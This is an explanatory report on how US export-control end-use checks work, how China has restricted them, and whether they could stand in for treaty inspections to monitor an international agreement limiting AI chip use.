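# US end-use checks abroad as a substitute for treaty inspection rights

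## What is an end-use check, and why compare it with a treaty inspection?

An end-use check is a visit by US officials to a foreign company to confirm that the company is genuine and that it is using, or will use, a controlled American product as stated. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, or "the Bureau"), part of the US Commerce Department, runs these checks. It deals with "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, aircraft parts, laboratory equipment and, more recently, the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

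An end-use check looks much like an inspection under an arms control treaty. In both, officials travel to a site in another country, look at equipment and compare what they find with what they were told beforehand. But a treaty inspector gets in because the government of the country being visited (the host government) agreed to it by treaty, while the Bureau's officers are enforcing an American regulation on another country's territory. The comparison matters for AI because governments could agree to limit advanced AI but not agree on inspectors. The export checks already exist, and the rules behind them already apply to AI chips.

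### What the Bureau does

According to the Commerce Department's *Un Country Commercial Guide*, a page for American exporters, the Bureau has two arms. Export Administration processes license applications and drafts the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and Export Enforcement makes sure companies follow them. The EAR get their legal authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The State Department handles exports of weapons themselves.

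Kurland (2024), in *Statement of Kevin J. Kurland*, listed the enforcement powers for a Senate subcommittee when he was the senior career official in the Bureau's enforcement arm. Inside the United States, his agents could inspect goods, detain shipments and arrest suspects. The end-use check is the only power on the list that puts officers inside a foreign company's premises. The other listed powers over foreign companies work from a distance. The Bureau can fine a company or cut it off from American exports. It can also put the company on the Entity List, which requires a license, often refused, for specified exports to it. The milder Unverified List is for parties whose legitimacy the Bureau could not confirm.

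### Licenses and their conditions

Many exports need no license. The requirement depends on the product, the destination, the user and the use. When the Export Administration Regulations require a license, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which may consult the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. The Bureau processed about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025 and took an average of 62 days on each, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025.

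An export license is fairly narrow. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the part of the EAR on licensing, a license permits the export of the items listed in the application, to the parties and for the use stated there. Licenses for physical goods also limit quantity and value, and a license generally lasts four years. Suppose a license allows an exporter to send 500 AI servers to a hospital network abroad for medical research, and that selling them to a nearby university would also have required a license. The hospital network can't pass fifty of the servers to that university without new permission, even if the license never mentions universities.

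The Bureau of Industry and Security can also attach conditions to a license. According to its *Standard License Condition FAQs* (2014), a condition is a requirement on the parties named in the license, and breaking one violates the EAR and can bring administrative or criminal penalties. A condition might require the recipient to file reports, or prohibit military use where the applicant had left the use vague. The exporter must pass each condition on, in writing, to the party it binds. A foreign company that owns a product outright can therefore still be bound by written US conditions on what it does with it.

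The Bureau grants a license based on what the applicant says in its paperwork. If the applicant lied about something material, the license is void from the day of issue, and the Bureau can revoke any license without notice. These strong remedies are useful only if someone discovers the lie.

### How the rules follow a product abroad

An American-made item that is subject to the EAR remains subject to them after export, "wherever located", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Reexports and exports from abroad*. Sending the item on to a second foreign country can require a license, and so can transferring it to another company in the same country.

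Some foreign-made goods also fall under the rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers products in which controlled American content exceeds a set share of the value, 25 percent for most destinations and lower, or zero, in more sensitive cases. The foreign direct product rule also brings a product made entirely outside the United States under the EAR if it comes directly from specified American technology or software, or from a plant whose essential equipment does. One version of the rule covers advanced computing chips, so a chip that has never been in the United States can still need US permission to be shipped.

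The Bureau can enforce the rule with large penalties, at least against companies that depend on the American market. Kurland described a $300 million penalty on Seagate, a maker of hard disk drives, for continuing to supply the Chinese company Huawei after a version of the rule aimed at Huawei took effect. The settlement also let the Bureau cut off Seagate's export privileges if the company broke the terms. The Bureau has no jurisdiction over a product with no qualifying American link.

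There was a further gap for AI, because a company that could not buy advanced chips might rent them in somebody else's data center. This is a form of remote access, which means using computing power over a network from somewhere other than where the chips are. The Bureau had earlier advised that selling computing capacity as a service was not subject to the EAR, since nobody ships anything to the customer. It changed its position in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on November 19, 2026.

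The new rule requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world that supplies more than a threshold amount of computing power to companies that are based, or have parents, in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that this can apply to chips that are already installed. If a foreign data center later takes on such a customer and crosses the threshold, it needs the Bureau's authorization.

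It is unclear how firm the rule's legal basis is. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the rule as an apparent expansion of the Bureau's authority under the 2018 statute, and notes that the Bureau had backed a bill in Congress that would have granted such authority. This matters for an AI agreement because the parties would probably care about how people use chips at least as much as where the chips are, and control over use is the newer and less tested part of the Bureau's power.

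The EAR also cover exports that don't need a license. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a license for three groups of countries that raise security concerns, including China's group, and for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers in those five. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, again with exceptions. The interim final rule also formally ended a worldwide license requirement from January 2025 that the Bureau had never enforced. So chips can go to some countries under the EAR without a license, and those exports have no license conditions to check.

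### The two kinds of check

A pre-license check takes place before the item ships. Officials try to find out who the recipient is, whether it is reliable, and whether the statements in the application are true. If the buyer or the host government prevents the visit, the Bureau considers this when it decides on the license.

In a post-shipment verification, officials do some desk research, then visit the recipient after the item has arrived to see whether it is there and being used as the buyer declared. The visit ends in a rating. Officials are looking for diversion, the movement of a controlled item to a user, place or purpose other than the one declared. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) notes that the Bureau selects checks from both licensed and unlicensed exports, so even a chip that needed no license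 can be checked.

In fiscal year 2025 the Bureau completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries. Only 54 were pre-license checks. The other 1,786, about 97 percent, were post-shipment verifications, made after the goods had arrived. Export control officers, whom the Bureau posts to US embassies and consulates, did most of the checks. Before shipment the Bureau can use the goods as leverage by withholding them, but once the buyer has them, it can threaten penalties or the loss of future supplies.

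### What monitoring has to deliver

A treaty inspection right allows named inspectors to enter specified sites under rules the state has agreed to in advance. Inspectors usually check what they find against a declaration, which is the state's formal account of its relevant sites, materials or activities. In an end-use check, the license application or shipping record serves a similar purpose, but it is written by a company and describes one transaction, while a declaration is supposed to describe everything in the country that the treaty covers.

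End-use checks and treaty inspections both aim to provide monitoring assurance, which is justified confidence that a significant violation would be noticed in time to respond. An agreement can survive a few missing chips, but it may not survive the discovery, a year late, that somebody has finished training a forbidden model, because a finished model is easy to copy and hard to take back.

Assurance depends on access, recognition and coverage. Access means that inspectors can enter the site soon enough, and go far enough inside, for the visit to be useful. A government that can postpone a visit for six months gives inspectors very little access, even if it never formally refuses them.

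Recognition is the ability to tell a violation from permitted activity once inside. This is easy for some rules. An officer can count servers and read their serial numbers to check whether they are at the location listed in the paperwork. But even with good access, the officer can't tell by looking at the servers whether they were used last month to train a model above an agreed limit, or which company was using them from another country.

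Coverage is about whether inspectors reach enough of the places where a violation could occur, including undeclared ones. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) reported that the Bureau's officers verify less than 1 percent of the items exported each year to China and Hong Kong. That share is low, but a small sample can be enough for some purposes. Suppose inspectors visit 5 percent of all data centers each year, chosen at random. If a violation needs only one data center, they have a 5 percent chance of visiting it that year, but if it needs fifty, their chance of visiting at least one rises to about 92 percent (1 − 0.95^50). Adequate coverage therefore depends on how concentrated a violation can be and whether the violator can steer inspectors elsewhere. This calculation also assumes that every data center is on the inspectors' list, and a violator would try to keep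 its data centers off that list.

Strength on one of these tests doesn't make up for failure on another. Inspectors will learn little if they can enter any building in a country but don't know what to look for, or if they are highly skilled but can't get a visa.

### Why the comparison arises

Suppose several governments want to cap the computing power anyone may use to train a single AI model. The usual route is a treaty, which each state that makes or hosts large numbers of advanced chips would have to sign and ratify (formally accept as binding). Some states might take years to do this or never do it.

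US export rules offer a possible way around this. They already bind foreign companies whose governments have signed no treaty, because the Bureau can punish those companies or cut off their supplies. Under the November 2026 rule, for example, a data center operator in a third country must look into who owns its customers, regardless of its own parliament's position. In principle, the United States could write the terms of an AI agreement into its licenses and end-use rules, and those terms would then apply to buyers of American-linked chips in countries that never ratified the agreement.

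Governments would also face some pressure. In its November rule, the Bureau warns countries that tolerate evasion of possible consequences, including import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. Its annual report describes more cooperative partnership deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates that pair access to advanced chips with security commitments, though in those cases the governments did agree to terms.

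A rule of this kind could replace the signature on a treaty, at least for some companies, but it would not show whether anyone was complying. The United States and the other parties to an AI agreement would want to know that. The Bureau's existing tool for physical visits to foreign companies is the end-use check.

End-use checks already take place in dozens of countries, under rules that cover AI chips, so they could begin to provide some assurance before every state ratifies a treaty. But they were built to police individual American exports and carry no treaty right of entry, and they may be too easy to block and too sparse to show whether whole countries are keeping an agreement.

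## How is a check carried out, and who has to consent to it?

Staff in the United States choose which exports to check, officers abroad make the visits, and staff in the United States then decide on a rating. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement of Russia and Belarus Export Controls* (May 2026) divides this work into five steps: targeting, scheduling, inspection, documentation and reporting. A foreign company or government can do little about the steps that take place in the United States, but it can stop a check during scheduling or inspection, because both require the agreement of people abroad.

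### The five steps

Export compliance specialists in the Bureau's Office of Enforcement Analysis choose what to check, a step called targeting. They search shipping records, license records and intelligence reports for shipments, buyers and destinations that look risky. The Bureau guides them with an annual targeting strategy that gives priority to high-risk dual-use goods, emerging technologies and regions of strategic concern, though the auditors found that specialists applied it inconsistently. A supervisor has to approve each check a specialist chooses.

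A pre-license check usually starts with a license application. If the officials reviewing it have doubts about the buyer or the intended use, the Bureau may arrange a visit, according to *Export Controls* (2004), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

The specialist then asks the exporter for the license with its conditions, the export declaration, an invoice or airway bill, and a description or photographs of the product. The Bureau doesn't require this, but the officer needs something to compare the goods with. An officer who knows only the company's name and the type of product can confirm that the company has some servers, but not that they are the servers from this shipment.

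When scheduling a check, the specialist notifies the foreign government, the company, or both. The person making the visit, usually an export control officer posted in the region, works out the details with the US embassy and the host government. For countries outside any officer's area, the Bureau of Industry and Security sends Sentinel teams of special agents from the United States. According to the Bureau's *Sentinel Program* (2015), these teams judge whether companies are suitable to receive controlled goods, look into the parties to pending applications, and find out what happened to goods that have already arrived. They also teach foreign companies about the rules and meet host government officials.

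When the Bureau has to ask a foreign government for a check, the government has 60 days to make it possible, under a 2022 policy that Kurland described to the Senate subcommittee. If the government misses the deadline, the Bureau may put the company on the Unverified List.

GAO described the guidelines for post-shipment verifications as they stood in the early 2000s. The officer had to visit the company in person. The most important task was to physically inspect the goods, or to inspect the records showing what had happened to them. The officer also had to establish whether the company could account for the entire shipment and was using the equipment as the license stated, and to watch for signs of impropriety and evasive answers.

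Serial numbers are especially useful for checking servers, because the officer can compare the numbers on the machines with those supplied by the manufacturer. GAO mentioned a mismatch as one reason officials might be unable to reach a conclusion. Visiting the premises can also be revealing. In one case agents went to the address on the license and found no business there. The officer has to rely on records for goods that can't be seen, such as materials the company has used up, portable equipment out in the field, or parts built into another product. The check then depends partly on the honesty of whoever wrote the records.

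In a pre-license check there are no goods to inspect yet, so the officer concentrates on the buyer.

After the visit, the officer writes a trip report, recommends a rating and sends the evidence to the specialist. In the documentation step, the specialist enters all this in the Bureau's case management system, along with any follow-up that the result requires. The May audit gives the specialist five days from the check to do so. A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), came out in June and covers China and Hong Kong. It cites a Bureau guide with slightly different deadlines, which gives the specialist ten days after receiving the officer's results to submit a favorable check to a supervisor, and five days to submit any other.

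The supervisor makes the final decision on the rating, usually without having seen the site, and so relies on the file. The auditors found that specialists sometimes left out photographs, emails and shipping documents. Without that evidence in the file, even a careful inspection can lead to a poorly supported rating.

If a check has a bad result, the specialist puts the company on the appropriate lists and, if there are signs of a violation, alerts investigators.

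### The three ratings

A favorable rating means that the company is using the item in full compliance with the license and the EAR, and nobody has to take further action. But the officer saw the goods on a particular day, and the company could move them the next. The Commerce Department made this point in its reply to GAO, writing that a check holds only for "one point in time" and can't guarantee what the company does during the rest of the license.

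An unfavorable rating means there are signs of noncompliance, such as unauthorized use or diversion. The specialist should open an investigative lead and add the parties to the Bureau's internal Watch List, which flags them for closer screening when they appear in a license application. Commerce officials told GAO that an unfavorable check did not provide enough evidence to take enforcement action against a company, and a senior official described it as the opinion of two individuals. The Bureau would still have to investigate and, in a criminal case, persuade the Justice Department to prosecute.

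An unverified rating means that the officer could not complete the check. The company may have refused to cooperate or kept the officer out of part of the site, or the officer may have been unable to find the business or work out what had happened to the goods. The specialist should add the company to the Watch List and consider it for the public Unverified List. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General is not quite consistent about whether the specialist must nominate the company for the second list. It includes nomination in its outline of the five steps, but says in its findings that nomination depends on the circumstances and is not required.

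Partial results don't fit today's three ratings very well. In the early 2000s the Bureau also had a "limited" rating for visits in which officials could not account for the whole shipment. GAO's example was a computer that an Indian company had moved to its office in another city, where the agents could not inspect it. Without that rating, an officer who finds 88 of 100 servers has to choose one of the three based on what he or she can learn about the other twelve.

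### What American law authorizes

U.S. law authorizes the Bureau's officers to make these visits. *Enforcement*, a section of the U.S. Code that comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lists "prelicense inspections and post-shipment verifications" among the Commerce Department's powers. The department can also demand records from anyone subject to the Act and issue subpoenas, and a federal court can punish a person who ignores a subpoena. These powers work well against an American exporter, but a foreign company with no offices or money in the United States has much less reason to fear a U.S. court's penalties.

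It is less clear how far an officer can go after finding something suspicious. GAO stated in 2004 that Commerce's special agents had police powers at home, such as making arrests and executing warrants, but could not conduct investigations while performing post-shipment verifications overseas. The department had no authority to lead investigations abroad, though it could ask the customs service for help. An agent who noticed signs of diversion could presumably report them home as a lead, but could not question the company's suppliers or search its warehouse.

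This limit matched the statute of the time. The older law, as it appears in the U.S. Code (2017), allowed the department to conduct pre-license investigations and post-shipment verifications abroad, but other overseas investigations only to enforce one section of the law.

GAO's statement is probably out of date on American law. The 2018 Act allows the department to conduct investigations "outside the United States consistent with applicable law", without limiting them to one subject. But Congress could lift only a restriction it had imposed itself. It can't give American officers permission to act in Brazil or Malaysia, and "applicable law" may include host-country or international law that forbids the same investigation.

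### Consent from the host government

International law distinguishes making a rule from enforcing it. The usual categories are jurisdiction to prescribe (make law), to adjudicate (decide cases in court) and to enforce, as Ryngaert, a professor of public international law at Utrecht University, explains in a review of the *Restatement (Fourth)*, an American reference work on foreign relations law.

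States have wide freedom to make rules about conduct in other countries but very little freedom to enforce those rules there. A state's officials may not exercise government power on another state's territory unless that state consents or a treaty or customary rule of international law allows it.

The EAR fit this pattern. The United States can forbid a company in Malaysia to resell its servers, and American officials can punish the company from the United States if it does. But officers sent to search the company's data center would be enforcing American law on Malaysian territory.

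An officer carrying out an end-use check is a US official gathering information to enforce US law, and a host government may reasonably see that as its business. One could object that the check isn't really enforcement, since an officer who visits a willing company, opens no doors by force and leaves when asked does little that a private auditor couldn't do. This objection has some merit, and it may help explain why some governments have let the visits happen with little formality. But it applies only as long as everyone cooperates. If the company refuses, the officer can't insist without the visit becoming enforcement.

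Host governments have set different conditions for end-use checks. When GAO reviewed the checks in 2003, the Bureau could make them in some places, including Hong Kong and Russia, without notifying the government. Checks on Russian government entities, however, sometimes needed advance clearance. India had refused access to some facilities, but in May 2003 it gave the Bureau's agents access to every facility they requested. China had the strictest arrangements of the four, with a set procedure for every check.

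A host government can therefore consent by making a written arrangement, approving a particular visit, or simply not objecting. It can usually withdraw that consent later. Russia's relaxed practice in 2003 is weak evidence of what it would allow now. For an AI agreement, a good record of access in a country is evidence about current relations with its government, and could become useless fairly quickly if those relations worsened.

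### Consent from the company

A company can refuse a check even when the host government's trade ministry has agreed to it, perhaps because the company has something to hide or because its customers expect privacy. The ministry might be able to order the company to cooperate under local law, but the Bureau has no such power.

At least for licensed exports, the Bureau could get the company's agreement in advance by attaching a license condition that requires the recipient to keep records of where each server is, admit US officials and let them read serial numbers. This would not depart far from existing practice. GAO found conditions on 99 percent of the licenses that Commerce approved for what it called "countries of concern" in fiscal years 2000 to 2002. Commerce had 54 standard conditions and sometimes wrote others for specific cases. One standard condition prohibited connecting equipment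 to a wide-area network without specific US authorization, which arguably interferes with the owner's use of its property more than an occasional visit would.

With an access condition, the company would have agreed to the visit in order to get the servers, and refusing it would violate the EAR. Without one, the company can turn the officer away and truthfully say that it never agreed to a visit. The condition works only if the company knows about it. Only 5 of the 25 companies that GAO visited had a copy of their license conditions, although the Bureau has since tightened its rules on passing on conditions in writing.

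A company that accepts access as a condition of its license consents only for itself. Its government is not a party to the license. If the government forbids the visit, the company has to either break the condition or defy its own government. Most companies would probably break the condition, since the local authorities can arrest their managers. An access condition would also be of no use for chips that went abroad without a license.

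The Bureau could refuse to license exports to any country whose government won't allow checks. That might persuade a government that wants the chips, but the checks would still require its consent.

### An invented example: 100 AI servers

In this invented example, an American manufacturer has a license to export 100 AI servers to Northgate, a data center company in a country where the Bureau has no resident officer. The license lists the intended use as renting out the servers for weather forecasting and medical research. Its conditions prohibit military use and require Northgate to keep the servers at a stated address and admit US officials for an end-use check.

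Six months after delivery, a specialist searching shipping records notices that 12 of the servers traveled separately, through a freight company that appeared in an earlier diversion case. The specialist proposes a post-shipment verification, and a supervisor approves it. The manufacturer sends the license, the airway bills and a list of 100 serial numbers.

The US embassy asks the country's trade ministry for permission. The ministry agrees after three weeks, on the condition that one of its officials comes along. Northgate accepts a date, and two special agents fly in from the United States.

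At the data center, the agents confirm that Northgate is a functioning business at the stated address. They count 88 servers in the main hall, and the serial numbers match the list. The manager says that the other 12 are in a locked cage that only a customer's staff can open. After some phone calls, the customer sends someone with a key, and the agents find the remaining servers and check their serial numbers. They also look at the rental contracts, ask what each customer does, and take photographs. Their trip report recommends a favorable rating. The specialist enters the evidence in the case system, and the supervisor agrees with the recommendation.

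The check could have stopped at several points before that. The file entries below are also invented, but the ratings follow the definitions in the May audit.

| Stage | Who could stop the check, and how | What the file would say |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Neither Northgate nor its government can stop this | Check approved, visit pending |
| Request to the government | The trade ministry refuses, keeps postponing, or denies the agents visas | Unverified: the host government did not allow a visit |
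| Request to the company | Northgate ignores the request or won't agree to a date | Unverified: the company did not cooperate |
| Arrival | Northgate's guards turn the agents away, or the ministry official calls off the visit | Unverified: the agents could not enter the site |
| Server count | Northgate won't have the cage opened | Unverified: the agents saw 88 servers and could not locate 12 |
| Questions about use | Northgate refuses to show any contracts or usage records | Unverified: the agents could not confirm the stated use |
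| Final rating | Neither Northgate nor its government can stop this | The supervisor's rating, based on the evidence in the file |

An unfavorable rating requires some sign of a violation. Suppose the customer opens the cage, the racks are empty, and the manager produces an invoice showing that Northgate sold the 12 servers to another company. The agents have completed their check and found evidence of diversion. The specialist should put Northgate on the Watch List and open an investigative lead. Even if the buyer is across town, the agents can't go there and demand to see the servers. The Bureau would have to arrange another visit, which would also require consent.

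The access condition in Northgate's license makes a difference only if Northgate itself blocks the check. If Northgate keeps the cage locked, it violates the condition. The audit's definitions don't settle whether the check should then be rated unverified, for lack of cooperation, or unfavorable, for a violation of the rules. If the ministry blocks the visit, the condition doesn't help, even if Northgate is willing to cooperate.

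A check may also remain open without ever being carried out. In the June audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found approved checks on exports to China and Hong Kong that had never taken place and were still open in the case system. A ministry could cause the same result by repeatedly asking for another month, without ever refusing.

In most versions of this example where the check is blocked, all 100 servers might still be where they should be. Northgate would get the same unverified rating whether it hid 12 servers from the agents or offered them a full tour and its government refused them visas. That rating may be enough for the Bureau, which mainly needs to decide whether Northgate should receive more American goods. But the parties to an AI agreement would need to know who blocked the visit and why, because a government that obstructs checks across its whole territory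 is a much bigger problem for them than one uncooperative company.

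## How has China limited the checks?

China is the hardest case for end-use checks. It buys a lot of controlled American goods, a serious agreement on AI would probably have to include it, and its government has restricted the checks more than most governments have. It has refused or delayed some visits, and during others it has limited which goods the officers could check or how long they could stay.

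Refusals, delays and restricted visits weaken the checks in different ways. After a refusal, the Bureau knows it has learned nothing about the goods. A delay gives a dishonest company time to move equipment back to where it should be. A restricted visit can be the most misleading, because it may end in a favorable rating based on what the company and the ministry let the officers see.

### Access before 2004

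The United States spent more than 15 years trying to get China to agree to end-use checks. The first checks followed President Clinton's summit in Beijing in June 1998, according to the Bureau of Export Administration, which was renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2002. In 2000, the bureau announced its 100th check in China. Most of the 100 were on high-performance computers. The bureau's head of enforcement praised the Chinese trade ministry's cooperation but said much remained to be done.

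The pace seems to have dropped after that. In October 2003 Kenneth Juster, the under secretary who ran the Bureau, told reporters that it had made about ten on-site inspections in China that year, according to FreightWaves' *U.S. wants more assurance of export compliance from China* (2003). He contrasted China with 85 countries where the Bureau could make such visits freely. By GAO's count, the Bureau approved roughly 880 licenses a year for dual-use exports to China in fiscal years 2000 to 2002, so ten visits could cover only a tiny part of the trade.

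China was at least partly responsible for the low number of checks. Commerce officials told GAO that the Chinese government limited the number of checks each year and required a set procedure for each one. In a 2008 report on semiconductor equipment exports, GAO added that China also restricted the scope of the checks. The Bureau could still conduct checks under the annual limit, but it had to ration them. A company that knew the year's checks were used up would have had little reason to worry about one until the next year.

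When China did allow a visit, American experts could sometimes examine sensitive equipment closely. In February 2003 Commerce put together a team of engineers from its own staff and the Defense Department to check some semiconductor manufacturing tools. The team spent a day learning about the tools and how to tell whether the user was complying with the license. They then examined the equipment in China and concluded that the company had complied.

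Juster said that the 2003 inspections had found no wrongdoing. This is weak evidence that Chinese buyers were complying, since there were only about ten inspections and the Chinese government knew about them in advance. He also threatened that the Bureau would license fewer exports to certain Chinese companies unless access improved further.

### The 2004 End-Use Visit Understanding

The two governments reached a new arrangement, the End-Use Visit Understanding, in April 2004. It covered both pre-license checks and post-shipment verifications. It took the form of letters between China's vice minister of commerce and the American under secretary, according to a rule the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in 2006.

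The text of the Understanding is classified. The Commerce Department's *U.S., China Reach Agreement on Export Controls, Trade Promotion* (2004) briefly describes it as specifying procedures for the visits and providing for consultations if other issues come up. GAO reported that it also increased the number of checks the United States "would be allowed to conduct". That wording suggests some limit remained, though neither government has given a number.

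China's Ministry of Commerce controls access on the Chinese side, and does much of this by issuing End-User Statements. Each statement covers a particular shipment and lists the importer, exporter, end user and intended use, along with a description of the goods, their quantity and their value. American exporters applying for certain licenses must ask their Chinese customers to get a statement from the ministry, according to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*. In 2008 the requirement applied to certain licensed items worth more than $50,000.

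The statements' official purpose was to make end-use checks easier. They do help the Bureau, because the ministry acknowledges a shipment and its declared use when it issues a statement, so it can't easily claim later that it knows nothing about the goods. But the statements also give the ministry a list of the shipments that American officers might ask to see.

GAO treated the statement as a requirement for a visit under the Understanding. If that is right, any shipment without a statement fell outside the arrangement. In 2008 that would have included licensed goods below the value threshold and all goods that needed no license.

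For AI chips, the license requirement matters more than the value, because a single server with eight advanced AI chips costs far more than $50,000. For a time, some fairly powerful chips needed no license. The Bureau of Industry and Security complained in its annual report for fiscal year 2025 that the previous administration had allowed exports of Nvidia's H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market, without a license. Buyers of those chips would not have needed an End-User Statement. If the Understanding still works as GAO described it, the Bureau had no agreed procedure for visiting the data centers where the chips ended up.

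Smuggled chips are an even bigger problem, because an arrangement based on declared shipments to China does little to help the Bureau find undeclared ones. The same annual report describes a criminal case in which prosecutors accuse three people of conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers made by the American company Super Micro to China through companies in Southeast Asia. If the accusation is true, the export paperwork presumably named buyers outside China, so the Chinese ministry would have had no reason to issue a statement.

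Still, the Understanding seems to have worked fairly well at first. In October 2004 Juster told reporters that visits had become more routine and that American teams were making them on the schedule worked out in April without "any resistance", according to *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004). The teams had found no diversion. Juster also said the Bureau could be more flexible about licenses for countries that gave it access, but not for those that denied access or made it excessively difficult.

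Juster was describing his own agreement after only six months, so some optimism is to be expected. A scheduled visit also gives the company time to prepare. But ending open resistance was a real improvement on the year before.

### Checks that the Bureau failed to make

Some of the missing checks in China were not China's fault. In March 2006 auditors found that the Bureau had not carried out any of the post-shipment verifications required by five licenses for exports to China, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Dual-Use Export Controls for China Need to Be Strengthened*. The auditors recommended that the Bureau's enforcement officers track such conditions, which suggests that the failure was mainly American. They also found 11 licenses that required the exporter or the user to submit technical reports, which nobody at the Bureau had reviewed for compliance.

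The Bureau also wasted visits in Hong Kong, where it had much easier access than on the mainland. It checked goods that anyone could re-export to mainland China without a license, which left fewer visits for goods that did need one. Finding the unlicensed goods missing would have revealed little, because the owner could have sent them to the mainland legally. The auditors blamed poor research before the visits and a failure to share intelligence.

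It is hard to tell how many other checks the Bureau missed, because Commerce kept the numbers secret. GAO looked at 1,466 licenses for semiconductor equipment and materials that Commerce approved for China in fiscal years 2002 to 2007. Of these, 903 (about 62 percent) had a condition requiring Commerce to make a post-shipment verification. Commerce told GAO how many checks had taken place but did not let it publish the number, saying violators could use such figures to work out which countries and products the Bureau was watching. GAO pointed out that such figures had been public before. It reported only that checks on this equipment in China "remain limited", even after the 2004 Understanding.

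Commerce's worry about helping violators is reasonable, but keeping the figures secret means outsiders can't tell how many checks the ministry prevented and how many the Bureau failed to arrange.

### The validated end-user program

In June 2007 the Bureau of Industry and Security started a program that relied on Chinese companies agreeing to visits in advance. Its *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007) let approved Chinese companies, called validated end-users, receive specified goods at approved sites without individual export licenses. In return, a company had to use the goods only for civilian purposes, keep records, and agree to on-site reviews by US officials. A committee with members from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State had to approve each company unanimously.

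An on-site review was supposed to go further than an ordinary end-use check. For example, American officials might go through a chipmaker's customer lists to see whether the chips it made with American equipment were going to civilian buyers. The Bureau also planned to review each company's reports and export data every six months and use the results to decide which companies to visit. It hoped that spending less time on licenses for well-known companies would leave more time for unfamiliar ones.

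The Bureau approved the first five companies in October 2007. Together they had accounted for 18 percent of the value of licensed trade with China the year before. Three of them, including Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), a large Chinese chipmaker, could receive semiconductor equipment or materials. All five had agreed to admit American officials, but the Chinese government had not agreed to allow this.

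That same month, the Ministry of Commerce announced that Chinese entities needed its permission to host foreign governments for interviews or investigations about export controls, so the companies could not keep their promises on their own. The Chinese government also asked the United States not to approve any more companies until the two sides had agreed on terms for the reviews.

Commerce tried to use the 2004 Understanding as a temporary solution. But the Understanding required End-User Statements, and the new program did not. In April 2008 Commerce asked the five companies to get statements voluntarily. Some suppliers kept using ordinary licenses to avoid the extra paperwork, which defeated much of the program's purpose.

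Commerce also asked to carry out one on-site review. It told GAO that Chinese officials had been receptive, but that the two sides had agreed to postpone the review while they negotiated. Nearly a year after the Bureau approved the first companies, the review had still not taken place.

In September 2008, GAO recommended that Commerce suspend the program in China until it had an agreement on the reviews and written procedures for conducting them. The Bureau's officer in Beijing had told GAO that she did not know of any procedures. Commerce disagreed. It argued that the 2004 Understanding already covered all inspections in China related to export controls, and that Commerce would adapt each review to the company.

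GAO seems to have had the stronger case. Commerce had described the reviews as critical to the program, yet it was still negotiating for the access it claimed to have. The immediate risk was fairly small, however, because only about 6 percent of exports of semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China had gone through the program since October 2007.

On September 2, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security published a notice revoking validated end-user authorizations in China. By then it was concerned about Korean- and Taiwanese-owned chip factories there, which could receive American manufacturing equipment without a license. The Bureau called this a loophole in its annual report. The factories now need licenses, and the Bureau controls their capacity and level of technology.

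The revocation lets the Bureau again refuse a shipment before it leaves, and licensed shipments can come with the End-User Statements that the Understanding relies on. But an ordinary license doesn't include a standing promise to host on-site reviews unless the Bureau adds one as a condition.

### The halt before October 2022

The best public description of visits in later years comes from Nazak Nikakhtar, a former acting under secretary at the Bureau, who spoke at an online event in late 2022. Export Compliance Daily's *New UVL Policies Could Lead to More Entity Listings* reports her saying that the ministry routinely "constrained" end-use checks while she was in government and sometimes gave officials only half a day to complete one. She also doubted that officials could leave a visit confident that nobody had doctored the company's books.

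Half a day may be enough to confirm that a machine tool is in the right workshop, but not to check every server in a large data center. If reading each serial number took one minute, an officer could check 240 servers in four hours, and a data center with 5,000 would take more than ten eight-hour days. The officer could check a sample instead, but this would work only if the company didn't choose the servers.

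Nikakhtar was speaking in support of a tougher American policy, and the article gives no dates for the short visits and no count of them. But her account fits GAO's earlier finding that China restricted the scope of the checks as well as their number.

According to the Bureau, China then allowed no end-use checks for more than two years before October 2022. A delay that long has nearly the same effect as a refusal.

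The halt overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic, which must explain some of it. China closed its borders to most foreigners in March 2020 and kept a quarantine for arrivals until January 2023. American agents could not easily fly in, and because cities sometimes locked down at short notice, even an officer living in Beijing might have had trouble reaching a factory in another province. The pandemic is enough to explain why few visits took place in the spring of 2020, without a political explanation.

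But the pandemic probably doesn't explain the whole halt. On October 7, 2022, the Bureau began setting deadlines after which a company could face tighter restrictions if its government prevented a check. The policy memorandum was titled "Addressing Foreign Government Prevention of End-Use Checks", according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, so the Bureau thought governments were part of the problem.

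About two months later Alan Estevez, who then ran the Bureau, reported a "change in attitude" at the Chinese ministry, which was now allowing checks on certain companies (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Seeing ‘Better’ End-Use Checks in China*, 2022). China was still quarantining foreign arrivals when it allowed these checks after Washington's threat, which suggests that pandemic rules had not made the visits impossible.

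However, China was starting to relax its pandemic rules in late 2022, so access might have improved anyway. The ministry's replies to individual requests would show how often it had cited the pandemic, but neither government appears to have published them. A reasonable guess is that the pandemic started the halt and the ministry then prolonged it.

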